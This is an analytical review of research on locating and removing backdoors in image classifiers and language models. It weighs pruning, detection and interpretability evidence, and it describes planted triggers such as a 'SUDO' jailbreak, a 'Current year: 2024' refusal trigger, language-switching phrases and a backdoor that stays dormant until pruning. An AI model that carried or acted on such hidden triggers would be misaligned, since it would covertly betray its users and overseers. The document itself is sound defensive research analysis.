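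The last run removed the most neurons, but almost a third of the attacks still worked. According to Wu and Wang, a large budget and a thorough search make too many neurons look sensitive, so the method can no longer pick out the ones the backdoor uses. The 233 neurons are only an upper bound on how many had to be removed.

For comparison, Wu and Wang trained masks on clean accuracy alone, without the disturbance. Against the patch attack, pruning more than 5% of the neurons with these masks also lowered ASR, but clean accuracy fell considerably. Clean accuracy stayed high when the masks were trained with the disturbance. This supports the idea that a fairly small set of neurons matters much more to the backdoor than to the ordinary task.

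The number of neurons removed also varied with the type of network. In the small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, removing two neurons was enough. In a fully connected network trained on the same digits, ANP removed 560 of 2,000 neurons to reduce ASR to 1.93%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%. Either the trigger relied on more neurons in the second network, or ANP was worse at finding the ones it relied on.

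### Clean networks have sensitive neurons too

Disturbing the neurons of a clean network also causes mistakes, though fewer than in a backdoored network. Wu and Wang had to prune about one percentage point more of the network after training the masks for 2,000 batches than after shorter training. They suspect that long training flags some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured what several defences do to a network with no backdoor. For each poisoned network, they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. ANP reduced the twin's clean accuracy by 2.49 percentage points when the benchmark they used set its pruning threshold by checking the attack success rate on the test set. A defender without the trigger can't measure that rate, and with a rule that didn't use it, the loss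 rose to 6.44 points.

So ANP also removes neurons that clean networks need for ordinary images, and some of its apparent precision depends on stopping the pruning at the right point. The right budget also varies between models, so no fixed level of sensitivity identifies a neuron as part of a backdoor. Wu and Wang used 0.4 for ResNet-18 but had to lower it to 0.2 for the smaller MobileNet-V2. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses 0.012 when it applies ANP to the adapter of a model that processes images and text.

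Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use the same disturbance to decide whether a network has a backdoor at all. They found that the results varied a good deal from one search to the next, so they added a second step. They learn a mask m over the outputs of the last hidden layer by minimising

L(features kept by m) − L(features kept by 1 − m) + λ|m|.

One detection method finds a mask, m, that keeps a small set of features sufficient to classify clean images correctly. It then runs a disturbed version of the network on the remaining features, 1 − m. In backdoored networks, accuracy drops sharply and the predictions concentrate in the target class. The same test has little effect on clean networks. On average, the method's detection rate was 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF, the best earlier method.

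The penalty λ|m| limits the number of *benign* features, and the method treats all the others as possible backdoor features, so it works without assuming that the backdoor uses only a few. Xu, Liu and colleagues also report that BTI-DBF may miss patch backdoors because the patch isn't prominent in the network's features. That explanation fits poorly with Cai and colleagues' observation that, in one network, a single channel dominated the second-to-last layer whenever the patch was present.

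### Shuffling the channels

Cai and colleagues based their detector on the trigger feature hypothesis, which holds that networks encode triggers in a few channels and clean images in many. Each filter in a convolutional layer has a separate set of weights for each input channel. Shuffling these sets pairs each channel with weights meant for another. If the trigger depends on one channel, a mismatch there should destroy its signal. A clean image activates many channels, so others can compensate.

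A simplified layer shows when this argument holds. Suppose the next layer computes S = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, where the a's are channel activations. Over all possible orders of the weights, the variance of S is

Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² ÷ (n − 1),

where ā and w̄ are averages. If every channel is equally active, the first factor is zero and shuffling changes nothing. In general, the first factor equals A²(1/PR − 1/n), where A is the total activation and PR is the participation ratio of the activations. Concentration therefore does make an input more sensitive to shuffling, but so does strong activation. In a layer of eight channels, an input that activates two channels at a level of 4 gives a factor of 24. An input that activates four channels at the same level is less concentrated but gives 32.

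The full test needs the suspect network and its training data, sorted by label, but no data known to be clean. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the input channels of the last n convolutional layers, for several small values of n.
2. For each image x, measure how far the output of the last convolutional layer moves: sₙ(x) = ‖f(x) − fₙ(x)‖, where f is the original network and fₙ the shuffled one.
3. For each class, compute the standard deviation of sₙ over its images. Plotted against n, this gives one curve per class.
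4. Score each class by how far its curve lies from the median curve and how much its shape differs, then look for outliers.

The last step uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Suppose nine classes score 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.8, and a tenth scores 6.0. The median is 1.45, and the median distance from it is 0.25. The tenth class is about 18 times that distance from the median, while the others are all within twice that distance.

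Cai and colleagues trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks for each of seven combinations of attack, dataset and architecture. They compared their test with Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small pattern that sends images to one class, and with STRIP, which mixes images together and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of backdoored networks above clean ones:

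| Attack and data | Network | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.669 | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.622 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | SENet-18 | 0.578 | 0.611 | 0.917 |
| Patch, traffic signs | ResNet-20 | 0.341 | 0.587 | 0.880 |
| Patch, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.612 | 0.543 | 1.000 |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.997 |
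| Warping, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0.954 |

The gains are 0.33 to 0.64 over Neural Cleanse and 0.29 to 0.54 over STRIP. The test depends on the target class being unusual, so it gets worse when there are several target classes. The AUROC was 0.902 with four target classes out of ten and 0.770 with five.

These results are impressive for detection, but they are only indirect evidence of concentration. In a patch attack, the images labelled as the target class include both clean and triggered ones. If half of them move by 4 and the other half by 8, the standard deviation is 2 even with no variation within either half. Any difference between the two groups could therefore make the class stand out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test also worked in the clean-label attack, where every training image in the target class carried the trigger. Cai and colleagues also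 report that the mean works in place of the standard deviation. But the triggered images could still have moved differently because they activated the channels more strongly.

A second experiment complicates the argument about backups. Cai and colleagues retrained backdoored networks for a few epochs on a tenth of the training data, shuffling the channels at every step. In ResNet-20 with a patch trigger, clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 16.2%, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. They attribute the trigger's survival to its sparse encoding, although their detector assumes that sparse encoding makes a trigger easy to disrupt.

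The two claims are compatible if the network learns during retraining to use signals that don't depend on channel order, such as total activation. Whatever the order, that total would rise whether one channel became very active or a hundred became slightly more active.

### Reading the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger has a large effect, so Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, expected the channels that detect it to have high constants. For channel k in layer l, an upper bound is

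‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × … × σ(W_{l−1}),

where σ(W) is the most that a layer can stretch any input. Every channel in a layer shares the factors for earlier layers, so only the channel's own weights matter when comparing channels within the layer. In practice, the method arranges those weights as a matrix and computes its σ. It removes the channel if the result exceeds μ + us, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for the layer.

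The defender has to choose u. Zheng, Tang and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the channels whose activations the trigger changed most usually also had abnormally high bounds. Pruning reduced the average ASR across seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.47% to 1.89% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.67 and 1.04 percentage points, respectively.

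The pruning rule also limits how many channels these repairs could have removed, because at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. That is 10% for u = 3 and 3.8% for u = 5. On Tiny ImageNet, the repairs therefore removed at most 3.8% of the channels in each layer, which brought ASR below 2% for six of the seven attacks. This is good evidence that a small set of channels was necessary for those attacks, although the experiment did not test whether ordinary classes depend on equally small sets.

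Choosing u is harder when the trigger is unknown. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, but that value did not work for other architectures. Large weights are also an unreliable sign of how much a channel matters. In a ReLU network, dividing a channel's weights and bias by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights for that channel by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. The channel's bound falls to a tenth of its original value, so the channel may no longer look unusual.

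ANP measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a channel, whereas this method measures how strongly a channel can react to the input. In Zheng, Tang and colleagues' comparison, ANP left an ASR of 86.22% for an all-to-all patch attack, against 1.06% for their own method. This could mean the two kinds of sensitivity identify different channels. But in three of the seven CIFAR-10 rows, ANP's accuracy and ASR match another defence's to two decimal places, so the table may contain copying errors. In Wu and Wang's own all-to-all test, which used a different trigger, ANP left an ASR of less than 1%.

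### Switching units off at random

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units, usually during training. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues apply it to a trained network to find the poisoned images in its training data. The defender trains the network on the suspect data and also needs a set of clean, unlabeled images about 5% the size of the training set.

The network classifies each image once normally and three times with dropout. The prediction shift uncertainty is

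PSU(x) = P_c(x) − average of P_c(x) with dropout,

where c is the class predicted without dropout and P_c is the probability the network gives it. Dropout lowers this probability a lot for most clean images but hardly at all for most triggered ones. The method flags any training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile for the clean images.

The defender can't tune the dropout rate on known triggered images, so Li and colleagues look for rates at which about 80% of predictions on the clean images change class. Among these, they choose the rate at which this share differs most from the share for the whole training set.

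Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found an average of 99.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the clean ones. When most of the data is clean, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that many clean images are flagged. For the patch attack, the method found all 5,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 4,700 of the 45,000 clean ones (10.4%).

Li and colleagues explain the results by "neuron bias", meaning that training makes some paths through the network favour particular classes. When dropout removes the details that identify a clean image, this bias determines the prediction, which in a backdoored network is usually the target class. The explanation does not require the paths to be few or narrow.

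Triggered images that keep their class because the trigger's signal survives dropout are evidence against reliance on a single unit. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 would remove a single essential channel in half of all passes. If any one of ten channels could carry the signal, dropout would remove all ten in only about one pass in a thousand.

But a triggered image's prediction may stay the same under dropout even if the trigger signal is lost. Almost all the clean CIFAR-10 images that changed class under dropout moved to the target class, and a triggered image without its signal would probably end up there too. Li and colleagues' pictures of the last layer's feature maps fit this explanation, since a clean image and its triggered version became almost identical under dropout. If it is right, the method would also flag clean images of the target class, which make up about a tenth of the clean data.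 That is close to the 10.4% false alarm rate for the patch, although the paper doesn't break the false alarms down by class.

On Tiny ImageNet, most of the clean images that changed class moved to a class other than the target, but the method still found 92.9% of the poisoned images. Some of the trigger's signal probably survived there, which suggests redundancy.

Dropping or disturbing neurons can also shift a clean network's predictions towards one class, so such a shift is not enough to identify a backdoor. In Li and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network, about 60% of the clean training images that changed class under dropout moved to class 3 (cats). Wu and Wang give the same class as an example of where their clean network's predictions moved when they disturbed its neurons.

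### Cutting paths and moving the decision boundary

Two methods from 2026 also remove parts of the network that they link to the backdoor. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) study a small network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. They poisoned 1% of the training data by setting one feature, the maximum "time to live" of a connection's packets, to 66 and labelling everything with that value benign. The feature normally lies between 62 and 64.

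The network uses ReLU hidden units, so it acts as a linear function on any single input. The contribution of feature j to the output for input i is φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where βᵢⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. Høyheim and colleagues computed these contributions for all inputs classified as benign and grouped inputs with similar contributions. One group contained 3,233 inputs, all of them connections with the value 66. The poisoned feature distinguished this group from the main group more than any other feature did.

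To remove the backdoor, they traced the active paths, the chains of weights that carry a signal from a feature to the output. They then deleted the weights from the poisoned feature to the first hidden layer that lay on the group's most common paths. Accuracy on malicious traffic rose from 5.19% to 90.91% with the trigger and fell only from 91.34% to 90.91% without it. A version with two poisoned features gave similar results.

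Here the trigger is concentrated in the *input*, because the attacker put it in one feature. Cutting that feature off at the first layer would stop the attack even if every hidden neuron took part in it, so a successful repair is weak evidence of how many did. The method also needs data that contains the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a correlation between features.

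Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, estimate the target class using only clean images, about 1% as many as the training set contains. They train a copy of the network to misclassify these images until its accuracy is close to chance, then pick the class with the highest average log-probability. This procedure always yields a class, so it can't show by itself that a network has a backdoor.

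They then retrain the original network so that clean images from other classes stay well away from the suspected class c. If z_c is that class's score before conversion to a probability (its logit), the main penalty is

max(0, z_c − highest other score + 3).

The penalty is zero only when some other class leads c by at least 3. A trigger then has to raise z_c more than before to change the prediction. A second penalty applies when the correct class does not lead every other class by at least 0.5, and the usual classification loss applies to all images outside class c.

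The method then compares the final layer's weights for class c before and after this retraining, prunes the input channels whose weights changed most, and briefly retrains the network to restore its accuracy on class c. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%.

The penalties seem to produce most of the defence's effect. By the sixth epoch of the first phase, before any pruning, the network classified most triggered images correctly. In a deliberately weakened test on the patch attack, ASR was 92.70% with the ordinary loss, 4.84% with the main penalty at a margin of 10, and 0.69% with both penalties. This success is not evidence that the trigger used few channels, because requiring a larger lead over the target class can defeat a trigger however many channels raise that class's score.

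Yang, Xu and colleagues also tested a backdoor that stays inactive until someone prunes the network, because the attacker hides it in the part that remains after pruning. Its attack success rate was 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after ordinary pruning removed half of the network. When they applied their defence first, the rate after the same pruning was 1.54%. A defender who removes units to look for a backdoor could therefore activate an inactive one.

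## Which parts of a language model carry a trigger?

There are more places to look for a backdoor in a language model than in an image classifier. The trigger's signal could pass through attention heads, MLP neurons or directions in the residual stream. It also has to move from the words of the trigger to the position where the model produces its next word. Researchers usually know the trigger, so they can compare triggered and clean inputs.

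Researchers have found small sets of attention heads or neurons whose removal stops some backdoors, but the sets they find depend a good deal on the search method. For the trigger that has been traced most completely, many heads seem to detect it together.

### Heads that react to the trigger

An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token (a word or part of a word) and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that triggers received more weight than other tokens in backdoored models, with large differences between heads. The gap was much wider among the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention. Clean models showed no such gap, and backdoored models showed it only on triggered inputs. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*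 (2025) similarly found that triggers make certain heads produce very consistent attention patterns.

These findings, like the early ones in image classifiers, are about activity. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) instead intervened on individual heads. It replaced a head's attention weights with equal weights on every token up to the current one, so the head still passed information along but no longer selected which tokens to draw it from. In the layers most critical to the backdoor, this lowered ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Such large effects from single heads suggest that the backdoor is strongly concentrated. However, a head that averages over all the text so far also sends later layers an unusual signal, which could account for part of the drop.

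MLP blocks may also carry a trigger. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an earlier study, found that the most important parts of the backdoor mechanism were the MLP blocks in early layers together with the initial embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

### Ranking heads by their effect

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ranked all the attention heads in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted three backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%:

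- **Fixed refusal.** The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request makes the model give a set refusal.
- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.
- **Mislabelling.** Extra sentences around a sports story make the model label it as world news.

Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards, using the residual stream at the last token. Information about the trigger is therefore available in almost every layer, but this doesn't show that the backdoor uses it. A model without a backdoor would probably also represent the fact that a request begins with "Current year: 2024".

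The ranking of heads does involve an intervention. It has three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered inputs.
2. Run the model on a clean input, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the target output becomes.
3. Repeat this over 1,000 clean inputs and rank the heads by their average effect.

The effect of a head is

P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n),

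where x is the clean input, y′ is the target output and n is the number of tokens in y′. The exponent turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so that long and short outputs are comparable.

Yu and colleagues then set the top-ranked heads to zero and measured the ASR that remained:

| Model and backdoor | No ablation | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
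| Llama-2, mislabelling | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen2.5, mislabelling | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

The paper's abstract says that ablating 32 attention heads, about 3% of the total, cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%. This holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2.

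The Llama-2 jailbreak is the best evidence of concentration here. Yu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model producing gibberish would have had a high ASR. The ASR of 3.52% therefore means that the model was refusing harmful requests again. They did not report whether it had also started refusing harmless ones, or the effect of ablating 32 random heads.

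The ranking may partly explain the weak results for the fixed refusal, because it measures whether a head is sufficient to start the backdoor, not whether it is necessary. In Llama-2, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%, yet removing the top eight heads barely changed ASR. Other heads or MLP blocks could presumably produce the refusal without them. Layer 30 is also close to the output, where a high score means less.

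Even the modest drop for Llama-2's fixed refusal was mostly an artefact of scoring, which counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact refusal sentence. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the result on new requests, with an ASR of 65.23% after the ablation of 32 heads. When another language model sorted the responses into good, strange, wrong and refused, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time. The ablated model had often begun its refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

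In the replication, Qwen2.5's answers to requests without the trigger also got worse once two or more heads were ablated, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Either the heads that ranked highest for the backdoor also contribute to ordinary answers, or setting their outputs to zero disrupted later layers. Replacing each head's output with its average over clean inputs would help distinguish these explanations, but the replication did not include this test.

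### A vector that switches the backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues also summed the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered inputs to make a "backdoor vector", then added it to the residual stream at the last token of clean inputs, one layer at a time. At the best layer, ASR rose from zero to between 26.56% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Vectors built from 32 random heads never raised it above 6.71% on average. Subtracting the backdoor vector on triggered inputs brought ASR below 5% in four of the six cases, but left it at 25.00% for Qwen2.5's fixed refusal and 55.86% for its jailbreak.

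This shows that a single direction can control the backdoor quite well, but not that only a few heads produce that direction. The intervention also differs from what the heads do in the model, because it adds up outputs from several layers and inserts the sum at a single layer. Adding the vector worked best at layers 3 and 5, well before some of the heads that contributed to it. The random vectors are an imperfect control because most heads had little effect on the backdoor, and vectors made from their outputs may simply have been shorter.

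Subtraction restored fewer good answers than the drop in ASR suggested. In the LessWrong replication, it reduced the ASR of Llama-2's fixed refusal by 95%, but only 30.47% of the answers to triggered requests were then good. The expected rate without the trigger was 65.63%, so subtraction recovered 46% of that rate. For Qwen2.5, it recovered 28%, compared with the 75% suggested by the drop in ASR.

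The choice of score changed which layer looked best. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate, but 69.5% of the answers were slight rewordings of the same refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers.

### Training a mask over neurons

Ranking heads one at a time can miss units that can fill in for each other. *SafeSeek* searches for a whole set at once by training a mask that switches each unit on or off. Each unit has a trainable number z, which gives a mask value m = sigmoid(z) between 0 and 1. If m is above 0.5, the unit works as usual. Otherwise its output is set to zero.

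This rounding creates a difficulty, because a slight change in z usually leaves the switch where it was and so produces no gradient. *SafeSeek* uses a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator. The model runs with the rounded switches, but the training program computes gradients as if there had been no rounding. (Without this step, the masks stopped the backdoor only by wrecking the model.)

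The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 100 examples were enough to train the masks. The units were neurons, which *SafeSeek* defines broadly as the individual outputs of the weight matrices in both attention and MLP blocks.

For backdoors, the method trains two masks together. One defines a clean subgraph, which should give the model's normal answer whether or not the trigger is present. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the target output on triggered inputs and depart from the normal answer on clean ones. Every unit also adds a penalty to the loss:

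m_c m_b + 0.5(1 − m_c) + 5m_b,

where m_c is its value in the clean mask and m_b its value in the backdoor mask. The terms penalise overlap between the two sets, removal from the clean subgraph and membership of the backdoor circuit. With the switches fully on or off, the penalties are:

| | In the clean subgraph | Not in the clean subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| **In the backdoor circuit** | 6 | 5.5 |
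| **Not in the backdoor circuit** | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty is lowest when a unit belongs only to the clean subgraph, so training assigns it elsewhere only if doing so improves the outputs by more than the added penalty. The method therefore tends to return a small set of removed units and a small backdoor circuit, however widely the backdoor is spread. If these small sets pass their tests, that proves such sets exist, but not that they are the only ones or that the intact model works through them.

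*SafeSeek* tested a refusal backdoor triggered by a meaningless Latin-sounding phrase, a jailbreak triggered by the letters "cf", and a mislabelling backdoor triggered by rewriting a news story as poetry. The table shows the share of units removed to make the clean subgraph, the ASR that remained, and the size of the circuit that reproduced the backdoor on its own. "New data" means inputs from a different dataset.

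| Backdoor and model | Units removed | ASR left, same dataset | ASR left, new data | Size of backdoor circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama | 0.42% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Refusal, Qwen | 0.18% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Jailbreak, Llama | 0.13% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreak, Qwen | 0.13% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Mislabelling, Llama | 0.14% | 15.2% | 30.1% | 8.9% |
| Mislabelling, Qwen | 0.08% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |

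Before the removal, ASR was at least 85% in every case. For the Llama refusal backdoor, removing 0.42% of the units lowered the score on a mathematics test only from 72.5% to 72.0%, and on a general knowledge test from 68.8% to 67.2%. The model also answered triggered requests properly again. The overlap in wording between its answers and normal ones rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, compared with 50.1% for the model before poisoning. This kind of check, which the head ablation in *Backdoor Attribution* lacked, makes the result good evidence that a small set of neurons was necessary for the backdoor.

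The poetry trigger was harder to remove from Llama, where ASR on new data stayed at 30.1%. Some of that may be ordinary error, because the target behaviour is a wrong label and a model without a backdoor will sometimes mislabel a news story rewritten as a poem. A style of writing also has no fixed tokens, so 100 training examples may not cover all the ways the model recognises it.

When restricted to removing whole attention heads, the method cut the ASR of Llama's refusal backdoor to 6.6% by removing 3.61% of them, or about 37 heads. On a similar backdoor, removing 32 heads chosen by Yu and colleagues' ranking left an ASR of 69.53%. The models and triggers differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a poor ranking can make a backdoor look more spread out than it is.

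In *SafeSeek*, almost none of the units that Llama's refusal backdoor needed in the full model were among those that could produce it alone. The paper treats the needed units, which are removed from the clean subgraph, as the backdoor circuit. They make up 0.42% of the model's units, while the circuit that works alone makes up 1.7%. If that circuit contained all the removed units, about 1.3% of the model's units would be in both the circuit and the clean subgraph. The reported figure is 1.70%, so practically the whole circuit is in the clean subgraph. The removed units and the circuit that works alone also barely overlap for Qwen's refusal backdoor.

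This could happen if the trigger needs the removed units only in the full model, where its signal has to outweigh the ordinary answer. The isolated circuit has little ordinary processing left to outweigh. Alternatively, the search may have built the circuit instead of finding it. Choosing which of many thousands of units to keep is a kind of training, and the masks were trained directly to produce the target output. Running the same search on a matched clean model would show how easily it can assemble a refusal circuit when none was planted.

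*SafeSeek* also tests the circuit by retraining only the circuit's units on clean data. In Llama, this left 98% of the parameters unchanged and brought ASR to zero. But ordinary fine-tuning also brought ASR to zero, so the result doesn't show that those units were the right ones to retrain.

### One trigger from input to output

Removing units shows which ones a backdoor needs, but not what each one does. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, traced one trigger through a whole model. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase switches it to German.

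In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the three-word French trigger in the eight-billion-parameter version. With the trigger at the end of an English text, the model switched to French 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries destroyed the effect. The model therefore seems to recognise each word separately and then combine the three.

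To find where this happens, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which returned the output to English, and then copied activations from the triggered run into the noisy run, one part of the model at a time. They measured how far each copy moved the output back towards French:

recovery = (D_patched − D_noisy) ÷ (D_triggered − D_noisy),

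where D is the average score of a set of common French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A part with a recovery of 100% would restore the whole effect of the trigger alone.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's tokens to the last position in the text. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. If the effects were additive, restoring the full effect would take more than 30 heads as strong as the strongest one.

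The trigger's signal stays in the residual stream at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30. No MLP block in this range adds to it. The attention block in layer 17 had a recovery of 22%, but with a standard deviation of 15 points, and zeroing its output did little to stop the switch.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but those in the middle and later layers classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal for French had to be present. They conclude that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that normally distinguishes the two languages.

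A defender who monitored those layers for signs of French would miss this trigger. It is less certain that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the French direction. The paper acknowledges that the average difference between French and English sentences was a stable direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the later layers had no well-defined axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. A nearly right angle would be unremarkable anyway, because the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about 1/64.

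The last layer's MLP block turns the signal into high scores for French words, with a recovery of 62%. That is a large share for one component, but the block contains thousands of neurons. It is also right before the output, where concentration is weak evidence that a trigger relies on a few neurons.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the heads that matter late in this process and asked whether they were specific to the trigger. They ranked heads twice by how much each raised the probability of a French or German continuation. One ranking compared real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length, and the other compared ordinary French or German text with English text. In models with one, eight and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten language heads, whereas two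 random lists would usually share none.

The trigger therefore uses parts of the model that also produce French and German without it. This makes pruning risky, since removing the shared heads should damage the model's ordinary use of those languages. Ablating them did make German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, a result Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

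The two studies disagree on some details. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the most prominent shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that contributed to the signal. One study compared the trigger with similar phrases and the other compared it with noise, and they also scored the output differently. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

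### A bottleneck in position is not a bottleneck in units

Kulumba and colleagues found that the whole mechanism passes through one position, the trigger's last token. When they replaced the residual stream there with the one from a run without the real trigger, the French output disappeared, whichever layer they chose. When the replacement came from a run with ordinary English words in place of the trigger, it removed about 95% of the effect.

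This locates the trigger's signal at one position in the text, but doesn't show that it is concentrated in a small part of the network. At each layer, the residual stream at that position holds 4,096 numbers, and every head and MLP block in the layer can add to all of them. The trigger's signal could occupy one of these numbers or be spread across all 4,096. Corrupting the position removes everything in it, including what the model needs to continue the text in English, which is why the intervention often produced nonsense as well as stopping the trigger.

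The experiment's design also partly creates the bottleneck. A language model computes its next token from the last position in the text, which here held the trigger's last token, so any influence on the next token has to reach that position by the final layer. Corrupting that position in the first layers also destroys part of the trigger itself. The middle-layer result is the informative one, because later heads could in principle have copied the signal again from the other trigger tokens, but they did not do so to any useful extent.

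The evidence that many heads read the trigger may understate the effects of individual heads. Kulumba and colleagues patched one head at a time, so heads that have to work together would each show little effect. They also used only random noise for these measurements, which can hide effects in early layers. When they restored the last position at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise but 47% with ordinary English words in place of the trigger. They explain that noise gives the next few layers meaningless inputs, so those layers can't finish combining the trigger. Because the measurements of individual heads come from the same early layers, the heads' effects may be larger than 3%, and some heads may stand out more than they appear to. Patching groups of heads, with ordinary words in place of the trigger, would show how many heads read it.

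### Feature directions at the bottleneck

If corrupting the whole position does too much damage, a narrower intervention might remove only the trigger's signal. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for one with sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for extracting learned feature directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a feature direction and each h says how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary has tens of thousands of directions, but training allows only a few to be active at once.

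For each feature, they measured how well it distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and from requests to translate into French or German. Their score, F1, is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested control in two ways. They set up to ten of the best features to zero on triggered prompts, and they added single features to clean prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, from several autoencoders in each row:

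| Trigger and place | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

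Features that detect the trigger perfectly can thus have almost no influence on the output. This is the clearest demonstration in a language model that features can be active without being necessary. They have little influence because earlier heads in the circuit have already written the signal into the residual stream by layer 15. The attention and MLP blocks in that layer can respond to the signal, but removing their response leaves the original signal in place.

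In the residual stream, a single feature usually accounted for most of the effect of ablating the whole set. In the best French run, ablating one feature lowered the switching rate by 67 points, compared with 79 for the whole set. For German, the drops were 90 and 92 points. This is compatible with many heads reading the trigger, since they can all write to the same direction.

The autoencoders behind these results were trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. This makes them more likely to develop a feature for the trigger, so the signal looks more concentrated than it might otherwise. With the usual share of about 0.02%, the best ablation at layer 15 lowered switching by 38 points for French and only two for German.

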